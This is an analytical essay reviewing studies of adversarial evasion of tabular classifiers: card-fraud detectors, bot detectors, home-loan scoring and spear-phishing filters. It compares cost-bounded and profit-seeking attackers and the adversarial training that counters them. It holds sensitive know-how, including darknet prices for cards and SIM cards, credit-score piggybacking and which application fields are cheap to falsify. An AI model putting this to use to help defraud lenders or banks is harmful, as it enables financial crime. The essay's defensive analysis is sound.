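The search needs thousands of fraud scores, which a real bank does not disclose. A thief who tested each candidate with a live payment would have many charges declined before one worked. The thief could instead try a transfer attack, which means working out the changes on a different model and hoping they also fool the bank's. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tested this with real card transactions and found fraud detectors vulnerable to it. A thief with a reasonable imitation of the bank's detector could therefore do much of the testing without live payments,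 though some of the altered payments would still fail at the bank.

### Success and profit on card payments

The next table gives the success rate of the graph search, averaged over the three kinds of detector, on the card payments and on a second dataset about Twitter accounts. The last column shows a utility-bounded attack with a margin of zero, meaning the attacker will spend up to the gain from each input.

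| Data | Smaller fixed budget | Larger fixed budget | Budget equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45.32% ($10) | 56.57% ($30) | 56.22% |
| Twitter bots | 80.24% ($1,000) | 85.35% ($10,000) | 21.63% |

On the card data, thirty cents' worth of changes accounts for the whole 45.32%, since nothing else costs less than $10. Allowing the thief to buy a card adds 11.25 percentage points. Requiring each attack to pay for itself removes only 0.35 points, because it rules out only payments that need a new card and are worth less than about $20, and perhaps a few worth less than thirty cents. The success rate at $30 is therefore a good guide to how many payments a profit-seeking thief can get through, although it counts a $25 payment and a $2,500 one equally.

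The search's reported success rate of 68.20% with no budget limit is hard to explain, because $30 should already buy every change on the list. The slower searches with 10 and 100 candidates succeeded only about 56% of the time without a limit, as one would expect from the prices.

The detectors also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Nearly every payment in the test data could get past TabNet, while the success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. That is not a good reason to choose logistic regression, though, because it was right only 62% of the time before any attack.

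Profit varied just as widely. Kireev and colleagues put the average utility of a cost-bounded attack at between about $10 and $125, depending on the detector, with the highest figure for TabNet. They define this as an average over successful attacks only, but some of their other results don't fit that definition. When they tested utility-bounded thieves, the average never rose much above $200, even though some of those thieves required a profit of at least $500 or $1,000 from each attack. For those thieves, an average over successes alone would have been at least as high as the required profit. The plotted averages probably count failed attacks as zero. That would make them a better measure of the threat than the definition suggests, and it would mean that the $10 figure, which is for logistic regression, mainly reflects how few attacks on that detector succeed.

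The card prices also help explain why Kireev and colleagues got almost the same results for the attacker who maximises profit under a fixed spending cap as for the cost-bounded one. This variant of the attacker solves

maximise 1[f mislabels x′] · [g(x′) − c(x, x′)]₊ over x′, subject to c(x, x′) < ε

The first factor is 1 if the detector makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the plus sign turns a negative profit into zero. With a cap of $10, a cost-bounded thief never spends more than thirty cents, so almost every success is profitable. With a cap of $30, the two attackers differ only on payments worth less than about $20. The variant thief would also avoid buying a card unnecessarily, but the ordinary search rarely leads to an unnecessary purchase.

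### Twitter bots, where followers stand in for dollars

In the Twitter data, evasion is expensive compared with the gain. The data cover more than 3,400 accounts, some run by people and some automated. The attacker owns a bot, wants the detector to classify it as human, and can buy likes, retweets and other activity on darknet markets. Kireev and colleagues list prices of $0.025 for likes or retweets per tweet and $2 for tweets and replies, presumably per unit.

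With $1,000 to spend on each account, the attacker succeeds 80.24% of the time. When the attack has to pay for itself, success falls to 21.63%. At least 73% of the successes at the fixed budget would therefore lose money. Judging the detector by the 80.24% figure would greatly overestimate the threat from attackers who want a profit.

But the size of that gap depends on the experiment's arbitrary choice to set the gain at $1 per follower, which makes a bot with 800 followers worth $800 to its owner. If a follower were worth ten cents, the attacker's budgets would shrink to a tenth and even fewer attacks would pay. At $10 per follower, the success rate would rise back towards the 87% that the attacker achieves with no limit. The experiment shows that a fixed budget and a profit requirement can give very different success rates on the same detector, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of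 Twitter bots are worth disguising.

### Training against half a new card

To defend the card detector, one would ideally run the graph search on every training example, add the altered payments to the training data, and repeat as the detector changes. This is too slow because each search takes between 1 and 10 seconds, according to Kireev and colleagues. One pass over 100,000 payments would take about 28 hours even at one second per search, and their training on the card data made 400 passes. They therefore trained against an approximation of the attack that can be computed with gradients.

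First, they turn categories into numbers. If the only cards are Visa and MasterCard, a Visa payment becomes (1, 0) and a MasterCard payment (0, 1). The training may then use points in between, such as (0.5, 0.5), although no real payment looks like that. The cost of a change to a category becomes

½ × (total movement of the numbers) × (lowest price of changing that feature)

A complete switch from Visa to MasterCard moves each number by 1, for a total of 2, so it costs the full $20. A halfway switch costs $10. Because the approximation uses the lowest price, its cost never exceeds the real one, and every change a real thief can afford stays within the budget. The budget also allows many changes that no real thief could make.

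For a fixed ε, the permitted changes now form a weighted L1 ball, which is the set of all changes whose movements, each multiplied by its price, add up to no more than ε. Gradient steps often end outside this set. The training then has to project the change back, meaning that it finds the nearest permitted point. If δᵢ is the proposed movement in feature i and wᵢ its price, the projection shortens the movement to

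max(|δᵢ| − wᵢλ, 0)

in the same direction, with λ chosen so that the total cost is exactly ε. Expensive features shrink most, because their price multiplies λ. Suppose ε is $10 and the gradient steps have arrived at a complete switch of device, email address and card, which costs $20.30. The required λ is about 0.026.

| Feature | Price of a complete switch | Share of the switch left after projection | Cost |
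|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | 99.7% | $0.10 |
| Email | $0.20 | 99.5% | $0.20 |
| Card | $20 | 48.5% | $9.70 |

The detector now trains on a fraudulent payment from a new device, with a new email address and about half a new card. A real thief with $10 can't buy part of a card, so the detector is training against an attack that can't happen. This training may still be useful, because a detector that relies less on card type is also harder for a thief to fool by buying a whole card.

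The approximation is even looser for features that are cheap to change. A budget of $10 pays for fifty complete changes of email domain, and the weighted ball doesn't keep the numbers between 0 and 1, so training can push them far beyond anything in a real record. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by requiring the numbers for each feature to be non-negative and add up to 1. This rule still allows half a card, but it excludes fifty email addresses. The paper reports that the original approximation performed significantly worse. Its own version goes back to one ε for all inputs, so it improves the treatment of costs but doesn't include the gain.

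Both training schemes in the original experiment use the same procedure, with 20 gradient steps for each payment. Uniform training projects every change onto a ball of the same size. Utility-bounded training gives each payment its own,

ε(x) = [g(x) − τ]₊

which is the budget derived earlier, with zero in place of negative values. The second scheme takes no more computation than the first, since the only difference is a number in the projection. With a margin of $100, a payment of $110 gets a budget of $10 and one of $2,000 gets $1,900. A payment of $80 gets a budget of zero, so the detector trains on it unaltered.

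Both schemes need a model that can be trained by gradient descent, so the defended detectors were versions of TabNet. XGBoost was more accurate without a defence, but it can't be trained this way. A bank that already uses XGBoost would lose about six points of accuracy by switching to TabNet, before any further loss from the defence. Later work by the same lead author is meant to avoid this loss by first training a neural network, then passing its numerical representation of the categories to a tree-based detector.

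### Which attackers each defence stops

Kireev and colleagues tested each kind of training against each kind of attacker. A uniform defence works as intended against a cost-bounded attacker, who has to spend more than the defender assumed to get many payments through. This test is weaker than it looks on the card data, because the real attacks costing up to $10 are the same ones that cost up to $1, so a detector that resists all attacks within the $1 limit also meets the $10 limit.

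Utility-bounded training is also effective against the attacker it assumes, and a thief succeeds only by accepting a smaller profit than the margin used in training. With the earlier $110 payment and $100 margin, the detector has trained against a budget of $10. A thief who also wants a $100 profit can spend no more than that, but one who accepts $50 can spend $60, which is enough for a new card.

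The utility-bounded defence is still better than no defence against a cost-bounded attacker, even though it assumes a utility-bounded one. It improves as the training margin falls, because more payments are then protected. But the attacker can succeed more often by raising the budget, and also attacks payments below the training margin, on which the detector has had no adversarial training.

The remaining pairing, a uniform defence against a utility-bounded thief, is the one where the bank's invented detector did so badly. In the experiment, uniform training did help on card payments, and it helped more as ε increased. The reason is probably that evasion never costs more than $20.30, however large the payment. A detector that really withstands a $30 attacker has nothing to fear from a thief who would spend $2,000, since that thief has nothing more to buy. Even at $10, training against half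 a card should give some protection against thieves who buy a whole one. (On home loans, where changes can cost thousands of dollars, uniform training helped much less.)

So a defender can protect all card payments equally without leaving the most valuable ones open. The defender chooses a budget large enough to cover the most expensive evasion and applies it to every payment. But the detector then has to resist $20 attacks on $5 payments, which would lose a thief money, and this makes it less accurate.

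### Whether the defence is worth its cost in accuracy

Kireev and colleagues judge every defence against two simple alternatives. One is to do nothing, which gives an accuracy of 0.755 on the card data. The other is to remove every feature that the thief can change (the device, email domain and card type), which lowers accuracy to 0.685 but makes evasion impossible for the assumed attacker. A defence is worth having only if it is harder to evade than the first and more accurate than the second.

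On the Twitter data, removing the changeable features lowered accuracy only from 0.775 to 0.773, so there was no reason to train a defence, and Kireev and colleagues did not test one.

The card detectors had these accuracies after training:

| Uniform budget, ε | Accuracy | Utility margin, τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.73 | $500 | 0.75 |
| $3 | 0.72 | $200 | 0.73 |
| $10 | 0.69 | $100 | 0.70 |
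| $30 | 0.66 | $50 | 0.69 |
| – | – | $20 | 0.69 |
| – | – | $10 | 0.66 |
| – | – | $0 | 0.68 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Accuracy is higher at a margin of $0 than at $10, even though the $0 defence is stricter. The undefended TabNet is at 0.77 in the plots but 0.755 in the table of baselines.

The uniform defence at $30 is worse than simply removing the three features. A detector without them is more accurate, and the thief has no means of evading it. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge this, but they do not mention that the same objection applies to the utility-bounded defences with margins of $0 and $10. Their slides describe the defences with margins from $0 to $50 as the strongest, but none of these is more than half a point better than removing the features.

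The prices would lead us to expect this. If the margin is zero, an attacker can afford all three changes on any payment above $20.30, so the detector can't safely use any of the three features on those payments. It can use the type of card on payments below about $20, but that can't be worth much to a bank. Removing the features is easier than training the detector for 400 passes to ignore them.

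The useful defences are in the middle of the table, where a uniform budget of $1 and a margin of $200 both give an accuracy of 0.73. If each detector resists exactly the attacks it trained against, the two have different effects on the earlier thief with payments of $15, $200 and $2,000. The uniform detector forces the thief to buy a card for every payment, so the thief gives up on the $15 payment and makes $2,159.40 on the other two. The utility-bounded detector blocks the $2,000 payment, but the thief can still get the other two through for thirty cents each and makes $214.40.

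Even if all the thief's payments are $200, the uniform detector is no better for the bank. It costs the thief an extra $20 per payment, but the bank loses $200 each time with either detector. In this idealised comparison, the uniform detector saves the bank money only on payments of less than $20.30. It does stop a thief who can't get another card, however much the thief hopes to steal, and it is also safer if the thief can choose the amount and stay under $200.

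The measured results were less one-sided but supported the same conclusion. Kireev and colleagues found that, at equal accuracy, a utility-bounded attacker consistently made less from detectors with utility-bounded training than from those with uniform training. Against a cost-bounded attacker, uniform training did better when the attacker's budget was small, and utility-bounded training did better when it was largest. They conclude that a defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect should use utility-bounded training. This seems right for card payments, where most attackers presumably want money, as long as the margin isn't too low.

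*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), published by the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, reports a similar loss of performance when nobody attacks, at under 7%. It also reports that its training prevents performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks. The two results come from different data and methods, so they agree only roughly, but both suggest that a bank using this protection would lose some performance when nobody attacks.

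Accuracy is a crude measure of the harm a defence does, since it counts every error equally. Missing a $2,000 fraud lowers it as much as missing a $15 one, and so does blocking an honest customer. Accuracy also depends on the mix of payments in the test. A detector that guesses scores 0.500 on the card data but 0.566 on the Twitter data, which suggests that it always guesses the more common class and that the card test contained about as many frauds as honest payments. In a bank's real traffic, honest payments vastly outnumber frauds, and most of the harm from a less accurate detector falls on customers whose cards stop working.

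Utility-bounded training probably reduces accuracy mostly for people making large purchases, because those are the payments for which the detector has to ignore the card, the email address and the device. The reported accuracies combine payments of all sizes, so they don't show how much less accurate the detector becomes for someone buying a $2,000 sofa.

The defender also has to estimate the prices the thief pays, and Kireev and colleagues say that relying on such estimates is the main limitation of their work. If cards cost $8 instead of $20, a thief with $10 can buy one, and a uniform defence designed for a $10 budget and a $20 card may no longer hold for any payment. A utility-bounded defence with a margin of $100 already allows for the thief buying a card for any payment above about $120, so the cheaper card matters only for payments between $108 and $120.

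## Home loans, where one assumed budget covered every applicant

A uniform defence can work on card payments because no evasion in that experiment costs more than $20.30. Home loans have no such limit, since an applicant can always spend more to raise their income or credit score. Kireev and colleagues' third experiment, on home loans, is the main evidence that a uniform defence can fail against an attacker who wants profit, and may even help that attacker.

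The data come from another Kaggle competition and describe about 300,000 applicants. The classifier predicts whether each will repay or default. It uses 33 features, and Kireev and colleagues assume an applicant can change 28 of them. The attacker wants approval for an application the classifier would reject, and the gain is the full amount of credit.

Default is hard to predict from these features. TabNet was right on 68% of applications and XGBoost on 65%, while logistic regression did no better than guessing. Without the 28 features that an applicant could change, TabNet's accuracy falls from 68.0% to 55.6%. A random guess is right 50.1% of the time, so most of TabNet's advantage over guessing comes from those 28 features.

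### The price of looking like a good borrower

Kireev and colleagues put the changes into six groups by price.

| What the applicant changes | Price | Features | Price of changing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the application, such as its weekday and hour | $0.10 | 5 | $0.50 |
| Phone details | $10 | 4 | $40 |
| Car, property, address, job and similar records | $100 | 13 | $1,300 |
| Education, family status, children | $1,000 | 3 | $3,000 |
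| Income | $1 per extra dollar | 1 | No limit |
| External credit scores | $10,000 per step | 2 | No limit |

(The published list omits the credit scores. It has 26 other features, which leaves two of the 28.)

Few of these prices come from a market. The $10 price is roughly what a SIM card cost on US darknet markets. The $100 group covers temporary changes, such as signing a car over to someone else until the lender has decided, and the $1,000 group covers forged documents, such as a fake diploma. Kireev and colleagues offer the $1,000 and $10,000 figures only as examples. The price for changing income is hard to defend as an estimate, because applicants can overstate their income for free if nobody checks it.

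The credit-score price rests on a real practice called piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit record shares it with a buyer for a fee. Scores in the model run from 0 to 1. Kireev and colleagues assume that the donor has a perfect score and that sharing moves the buyer's score, x, to the average of the two:

x₁ = (x + 1) / 2

The buyer's shortfall from a perfect score is then

1 − x₁ = (1 − x) / 2

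so each purchase halves the shortfall. After n purchases it is (1 − x) / 2ⁿ. To reach a target score x′, the buyer needs

n = log₂ [ (1 − x) / (1 − x′) ]

purchases, which cost $10,000 each:

c(x, x′) = 10,000 × log₂ [ (1 − x) / (1 − x′) ]

Going from 0.50 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.90 to 0.95. No finite sum buys a perfect score, but piggybacking is powerful in this model. Someone with the worst possible score could reach 0.97 with five donors, for $50,000. Kireev and colleagues say the model isn't fully realistic, because nobody outside the credit agencies knows how they compute scores.

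The logarithm would be awkward for adversarial training, which needs each unit of movement in a feature to cost the same. The classifier therefore receives log₂(1 − x) in place of the score x. On that scale, every purchase moves the feature by 1, whatever the current score. Adversarial training also allows part of a step, as it allowed half a new card in the previous experiment. For example, $4,000 buys four tenths of a favour and raises a score of 0.50 to about 0.62, although a real donor might not sell part of a favour.

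### Half a million dollars for a few small changes

Without a defence, cost-bounded attacks brought an average utility of $400,000 to $600,000. Kireev and colleagues gave the attacker budgets from $1 to $10,000, but their plot of the average cost of a successful attack only goes up to about $20. Success rates were high at every budget, plotted on an axis from 80% to 100%. Even with $1, the attacker can change all five of the cheapest features, which was evidently often enough to succeed.

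A $20 attack costs 0.004% of the value of a $500,000 loan. Evading an undefended home-loan classifier costs so little that requiring each attack to cover its cost rules out none of them, whereas the same requirement ruled out most of the successful attacks in the Twitter bot case.

The defended classifiers were TabNet models, trained as in the card experiment with either one budget for everyone or a budget of g(x) − τ for each applicant.

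| Uniform budget, ε | Accuracy | Utility margin, τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.68 | $1,000,000 | 0.68 |
| $100 | 0.67 | $800,000 | 0.66 |
| $300 | 0.67 | $600,000 | 0.61 |
| $1,000 | 0.67 | $400,000 | 0.60 |
| $4,000 | 0.63 | $300,000 | 0.57 |

Uniform training worked against cost-bounded attackers, the kind it was designed for, who had to spend more than the training budget to make a substantial profit. But against utility-bounded attackers, who wanted at least $300,000 from each loan, it was little better than no defence. The classifier trained at ε = $4,000 increased these attackers' utility. It was also the least accurate of the five, so the lender gave up five points of accuracy as well.

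Training by gain lowered both the success rate and the utility of utility-bounded attackers. Kireev and colleagues report that even at a margin of $1 million, the success rate fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. They don't specify which attacker this refers to, or whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Stricter margins reduced accuracy, which at $300,000 was 0.57, barely above the 0.556 the lender could get by dropping every changeable feature.

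Training by gain also helped against cost-bounded attackers, although it was not designed for them. Those attackers could still increase their success rate and profit by raising their budget.

### Whether total profit rose as well

The claim that a uniform defence can backfire depends on what the utility figures measure. If the figures are averages over successful attacks only, as Kireev and colleagues define them, they could rise even while the attackers' total profit fell.

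But as with the card data, the plotted values don't fit that definition. The utility-bounded attackers require at least $300,000 per loan, and some require $800,000 or more, yet Kireev and colleagues report an average utility of $200,000 to $400,000 for such attacks on undefended classifiers. The averages probably count a failed attack as zero. If so, the increase at ε = $4,000 is an increase in profit per application tested, which is much closer to what a lender would want to know.

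The average is still not quite a measure of total profit, because the metrics cover only applications that the classifier gets right before any attack. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.63, so the defended classifier gets about 7% fewer right. If the average covers all of these equally, it would have to rise by about 8% for the total to rise. Kireev and colleagues plot the increase but don't give a figure for it. Most of the extra mistakes may have been rejections of honest borrowers, in which case the number of bad applications open to attack hardly changed. If the mistakes were on bad applications, the lender now approves some of those even without an attack.

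The paper's appendix lists uniform training budgets of $1, $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, but not the $4,000 budget on which the finding depends. The conference version plots a classifier trained at $4,000, with its accuracy, so the classifier evidently exists. The appendix also omits the $300 budget and the $1 million margin, which suggests that the list is out of date. Still, only one named classifier supports the claim that uniform training can raise the attackers' profit. The weaker claim, that uniform training barely reduces their profit, holds across all the plotted budgets.

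### Why a single budget did so little

The price list suggests an explanation, though Kireev and colleagues did not test it. The first four groups in the table cover every change except those to income and credit scores, and together they cost $4,340.50, less than 1% of a $500,000 loan.

An attacker who wants a $500,000 loan and a profit of at least $300,000 can spend $200,000. After making every change in those four groups, this attacker still has enough for 19 credit-score steps. If both scores start at 0.50, ten steps on one and nine on the other bring them to about 0.9995 and 0.9990. The attacker can spend the remaining $5,659.50 on income.

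Training at ε = $4,000 prepares a classifier for an attacker with that budget, who could make most of the category changes but could raise income by only $4,000, or one credit score by less than half a step. The training would therefore make the classifier rely less on the categories and more on income and credit scores, which an attacker with $200,000 can change across almost their full range. The undefended classifier may have relied on more features, which could explain why the defended one was more profitable to attack.

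On card payments, a uniform budget of $30 covered every possible change. Covering every possible change on home loans would take a uniform budget as large as the largest loan, which would leave the classifier little information to use.

Training by gain avoids the problem by giving large loans large budgets, but with these prices most loans get either no protection or protection against nearly everything. With a margin of $600,000, a loan of $600,000 has a budget of zero, so the classifier trains on it unaltered. A loan of $604,341 has enough for every change in the first four groups, and very few loans fall between these amounts. Income and credit scores make the division a little less sharp, since larger budgets buy more of each.

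The accuracies offer a rough check. Suppose the classifier really did act as a switch, with an accuracy of 0.556 on loans above the margin and 0.680 on the rest. An overall accuracy of a would then imply that the share of loans above the margin is

(0.680 − a) / (0.680 − 0.556)

This puts 89% of loans above $300,000, 65% above $400,000, 56% above $600,000, 16% above $800,000 and none above $1 million. Loans with those shares would average between about $476,000 and $663,000, which agrees well with the $400,000 to $600,000 that attacks on the undefended classifiers gained. Rounding in the accuracies could shift each share by about four percentage points.

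At $1 million, however, the success rate fell by 40%, even though a pure switch would protect almost nobody. The defence must therefore give some protection to loans below the margin. This is plausible because the same network evaluates every loan. If it learns to ignore the weekday of a large application, it may ignore the weekday of a small one too. The weekday is probably such a weak predictor of default that ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy.

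The approximation used in training may also explain a weakness in the stricter defences. At margins below $500,000, training didn't completely stop attackers who wanted larger profits, even though their attacks were within the budgets assumed in training. On an $800,000 loan with a margin of $300,000, the training budget is $500,000. The approximation puts no limit on how far a number can move, so that budget pays for five million complete changes of weekday. Training against such values doesn't necessarily teach a classifier to withstand a change from Tuesday to Wednesday.

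### Who would turn down $290,000?

The margins are hard to believe. With a margin of $300,000, an attacker who could make about $290,000 by spending $20 would decline. Real attackers would take the money, so a realistic margin is close to zero. But at zero, almost every applicant has a budget large enough to change every category, and accuracy would presumably end up near 0.556, the accuracy of a classifier without the changeable features.

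The loan amount also overstates the attacker's gain, because the lender can usually recover part of a home loan by taking the house. If the attacker keeps only a tenth of the credit, a $500,000 loan is worth $50,000 to them. That is more than eleven times the price of all the category changes, so the uniform defence at $4,000 still fails. The smaller gain would, however, make margins in the hundreds of thousands even less realistic.

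The switch is probably the useful part of the result for a lender. The lender could keep the more accurate classifier for small loans and check documents by hand above a threshold. Checking would make false documents more expensive, whereas adversarial training takes their price as given. Loans just below the threshold would still be profitable to attack, as they are with training by gain.

### Whether an applicant could make the changes

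Kireev and colleagues say they avoided features that depend on one another, and they treat the changeable features as independent, but some of those features are linked. Three yes-or-no fields record whether the applicant's registered address and home are in different cities, whether the registered address and workplace are, and whether the home and workplace are. If any two answers are no, the third must be no too. This rules out the three of the eight combinations that have exactly one yes, so an applicant for whom all three answers are no can't change just one of them.

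A consistent lie would cost $200 instead of $100, which is trivial compared with the loan. But a lender's software could reject an impossible record before it reaches the classifier, so some of the attacks that succeeded in the experiment may not work in practice. Staff could also catch conspicuous changes. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites earlier work with a major bank, where it still mattered that changes were inconspicuous because staff checked applications by hand. Conspicuous changes are riskier for someone asking for half a million dollars than for a card thief, whose payment nobody reads.

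Simonetto and colleagues say their earlier attack was the only published one for tabular data that supported relationships between fields. Their newer attack adds a repair step that, after each change, recalculates any field that a rule defines in terms of others. They count an attack as successful only if the final record obeys all the rules.

*FraudBench* shows how much such a step can matter. Its loan data come from Lending Club, an American lending platform, and link the amount borrowed, L, the monthly interest rate, r, and the number of monthly payments, t, to the instalment:

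instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the instalment to $222.44 and changes nothing else, the record describes a loan that can't exist. If the attack also extends the term to 60 months, the record is consistent again.

*FraudBench* ran the same basic attack on a neural network in three ways. The first ignored the rules and then filtered out the impossible records, which left an average of 3.7 altered records that changed the network's prediction. The second recalculated the instalment after every step, and the count rose to 2,071. The third also froze the fields that a borrower can't edit, such as credit-bureau records, and the count rose to 2,832.3, or roughly one in ten of the loans under test. Freezing those fields probably helped because they have their own rules, which an attack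 can't break if it leaves the fields alone. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

This is good evidence against dismissing the home-loan attacks just because some of the altered records are impossible. An attacker who follows the rules may still find many other attacks. But on *FraudBench*'s online-payment data, freezing the fields outside the attacker's control cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. The result depends on how much the classifier relies on features the attacker controls, and the home-loan classifier gets most of its advantage over guessing from those features.

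The counts may still overstate the threat, because they include any changed prediction. Some of these changes make a good borrower look like a bad one, which no applicant would want.

Adversarial training helped on the Lending Club data. *FraudBench* measures how well the network ranks bad loans ahead of good ones, on a scale where random ordering would score about 0.2. The undefended network scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 under it, which is worse than chance. With adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under attack. This training was uniform and was tested against an attack of the size it assumed. Kireev and colleagues also found that uniform training works in that case.

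Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, found much milder damage on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They let the attacker change only income, debts relative to income, credit-card balances and use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. The chance that the model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88 under the gradient-based attacks.

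After adversarial training, Niewzwaag and colleagues' neural network scored 0.95 to 0.96 on altered applications, better than the undefended network scored on unaltered ones. Resistance to the attacks can't alone explain this, because altering an application adds no information about the borrower. The attacks push applications towards the "fully paid" class, so the network may have learned to recognise the alteration and treat it as a sign of default. This would also fit their finding that the training helped much less against random corruption of the fields, which leaves different traces.

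Neither Lending Club study tests whether a uniform defence helps profit-seeking attackers, because neither includes the gain or a price for each change. *FraudBench* describes its budget as a stress test and leaves monetary budgets to future work. But the Lending Club data would suit such a test better than the home-loan data. The loans range from $500 to $40,000, with a median of $12,000. At Kireev and colleagues' prices, the category changes would cost over a third of the median loan, and one credit-score step would cost more than the full amount of at least a quarter of the loans. Budgets based on gain would therefore vary across the range where the changes become affordable, and training with those budgets could adjust the level of protection as well as switch it on or off.

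## Targeted email, where some recipients are worth more to attack

The value of a malicious email to an attacker depends on who opens it. In spear phishing, the attacker picks particular people and writes messages they are likely to trust, for example by posing as their boss. A payroll manager's computer is usually worth more to such an attacker than an intern's. A spam filter that assumes the attacker gains the same amount from every message ignores this difference, though this does little harm when the sender writes to everybody.

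Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, model an organisation that sets a separate filter threshold for each user. The same classifier scores everyone's email for maliciousness, and the filter delivers an email if its score is below the recipient's threshold. A lower threshold stops more malicious mail but also blocks more legitimate mail. One of their examples is an attack on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which the attackers took over an employee's personal email account and used it to write to 16 colleagues. One colleague opened the attachment, which infected the computer.

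### The organisation moves first

The miss rate, fᵤ, is the chance that a malicious email to user u gets through the filter. Lᵤ is the expected damage if the filter delivers targeted emails to that user, and it has three factors:

Lᵤ = (damage if u falls victim) × (chance that u falls victim to a delivered email) × (rate of targeted attacks)

An organisation can measure the chance of falling victim by sending its staff harmless test emails. It has to estimate the other two.

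The attacker can write to at most A users, because many emails carrying the same malware would raise an alarm. The attacker's gain is the sum of fᵤLᵤ over the chosen users. The organisation loses that amount, plus two further amounts for every user whether targeted or not:

loss = Σ fᵤLᵤ (over the A targets) + Σ [ fᵤNᵤ + FP(fᵤ)Cᵤ ] (over all users)

Nᵤ is the damage from mass malicious mail, and FP(fᵤ) is the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks when its miss rate is fᵤ. Cᵤ is what the organisation would lose if it blocked all of user u's legitimate mail. The model equates the attacker's gain with the organisation's damage. It leaves out the attack cost, so only the limit on targets restrains the attacker.

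The two sides play a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The organisation sets its thresholds, and the attacker then picks the A users with the highest fᵤLᵤ. Real attackers may not know the thresholds, but a defence designed on the assumption that they do doesn't depend on secrecy.

If the miss rate is the same for everyone, it drops out of the attacker's comparison:

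f·L₁ > f·L₂ whenever L₁ > L₂

When every user has the same filter threshold, the attacker always emails the A most valuable users. A stricter threshold reduces the gain from attacking them but doesn't change who is targeted, and it blocks more legitimate mail for all staff. The organisation could relax the filter a little for everyone else, letting more of their legitimate mail through without making any of them a better target than the A most valuable users.

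### Two users and one attack

Suppose an organisation has two users, and a successful attack would cause damage of 100 through one and 10 through the other. An attacker can email only one of them. If the filter has a miss rate of 0.1 for both, the attacker's expected gain is 10 from the more valuable user and 1 from the other, so the attacker targets the more valuable user. If the organisation instead sets the miss rate to 0.02 for the more valuable user and 0.2 for the other, the expected gain is 2 from either.

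However, the filter then blocks more of the valuable user's legitimate mail. Suppose the filter blocks a share 0.002/f of legitimate mail, blocking all of either user's mail would cause a loss of 100, and there is no mass malicious mail.

| Miss rates (valuable user, other user) | Attacker's gain | Legitimate mail blocked (valuable user, other user) | Organisation's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
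| 0.1 and 0.1 | 10 | 2% and 2% | 14 |
| 0.02 and 0.2 | 2 | 10% and 1% | 13 |
| 0.063 and 0.063 (best uniform rate) | 6.3 | 3.2% and 3.2% | 12.6 |
| 0.047 and 0.47 (best separate rates) | 4.7 | 4.3% and 0.4% | 9.4 |

Cutting the attacker's gain from 10 to 2 is not worth it, because the valuable user loses a tenth of their legitimate mail. The organisation would do slightly better with the best uniform rate. The best separate rates also make the two users equally attractive to attack, but with a gain of 4.7 instead of 2. Compared with the best uniform rate, they reduce the attacker's gain, the total amount of blocked mail, and the loss, which falls by about a quarter. The filter now misses almost half the malicious emails to the less valuable user, which is acceptable because a rational attacker has no reason to prefer that user.

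### A common value, with exceptions at both ends

Laszka and colleagues prove that this equalising is a general feature of the best defence. They begin with the miss rates the organisation would choose if it already knew whom the attacker would target. For a targeted user, the ideal rate fᵀ minimises

f(Lᵤ + Nᵤ) + FP(f)Cᵤ

For anyone else, the ideal rate fᴺ minimises the same expression without Lᵤ, which allows a looser filter. But if the organisation filters a valuable user's mail strictly and a colleague's loosely, the colleague may become the better target for the attacker.

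The theorem says that the best thresholds have a common value, Λ, such that

fᵤLᵤ = Λ

for every user whose ideal rate would upset the attacker's choice. A targeted user whose ideal rate would push fᵤLᵤ below Λ gets a looser filter than the ideal, because the attacker would otherwise move to someone else. An untargeted user whose ideal rate would push it above Λ gets a stricter one.

The exceptions are users whose ideal rates cause no such problem. Some targeted users are worth so much, or need their legitimate mail so badly, that they remain above Λ even at their ideal rate. The organisation keeps that rate and accepts that the attacker will write to them. Some untargeted users are worth so little that they stay below Λ at their ideal rate. If the second user in the example had a damage of 1, the attacker would gain at most 1 from that user even without a filter. The organisation would then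 give the valuable user the ideal rate of about 0.045. The attacker would gain 4.5 from that user, so the gains from the two users would not be equal.

Trying every possible set of targets to find the best thresholds is impractical, because with 31 users and ten targets there are more than 44 million sets. Laszka and colleagues instead fix a value of Λ and work out, for each user, how much more the organisation would lose if that user were a target. The A users with the smallest differences become the targets. The organisation repeats this for other values of Λ and keeps the best result, so it only has to search over one number.

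### Tests on two email collections

To get realistic curves for FP, Laszka and colleagues trained naive Bayes filters on two collections of real email. The first was a public set of 4,601 messages with 57 features each, split 80% for training and 20% for testing. The second was mail from the energy company Enron, with 500 features per message, 12,000 messages for training and 1,500 for testing.

Laszka and colleagues simulated 31 users with damages from 0.5 to 5.5. Each band of damage had about half as many users as the one below, to imitate the hierarchy of a company. The researchers compared their personalised thresholds with two uniform ones, the best against an attacker who picks targets at random and the best against an attacker who picks the users with the highest damage. A uniform threshold leads the attacker to those high-damage users, so the second is the best possible uniform threshold,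 and any improvement over it comes from personalising.

The personalised thresholds gave a lower loss in every case. The losses plotted by Laszka and colleagues run from about 4 to 10 on the first collection and from about 2 to 3.5 on Enron. They don't state the savings as percentages. The relative improvement was larger on Enron, and they report that it did not shrink as the attacker emailed more users.

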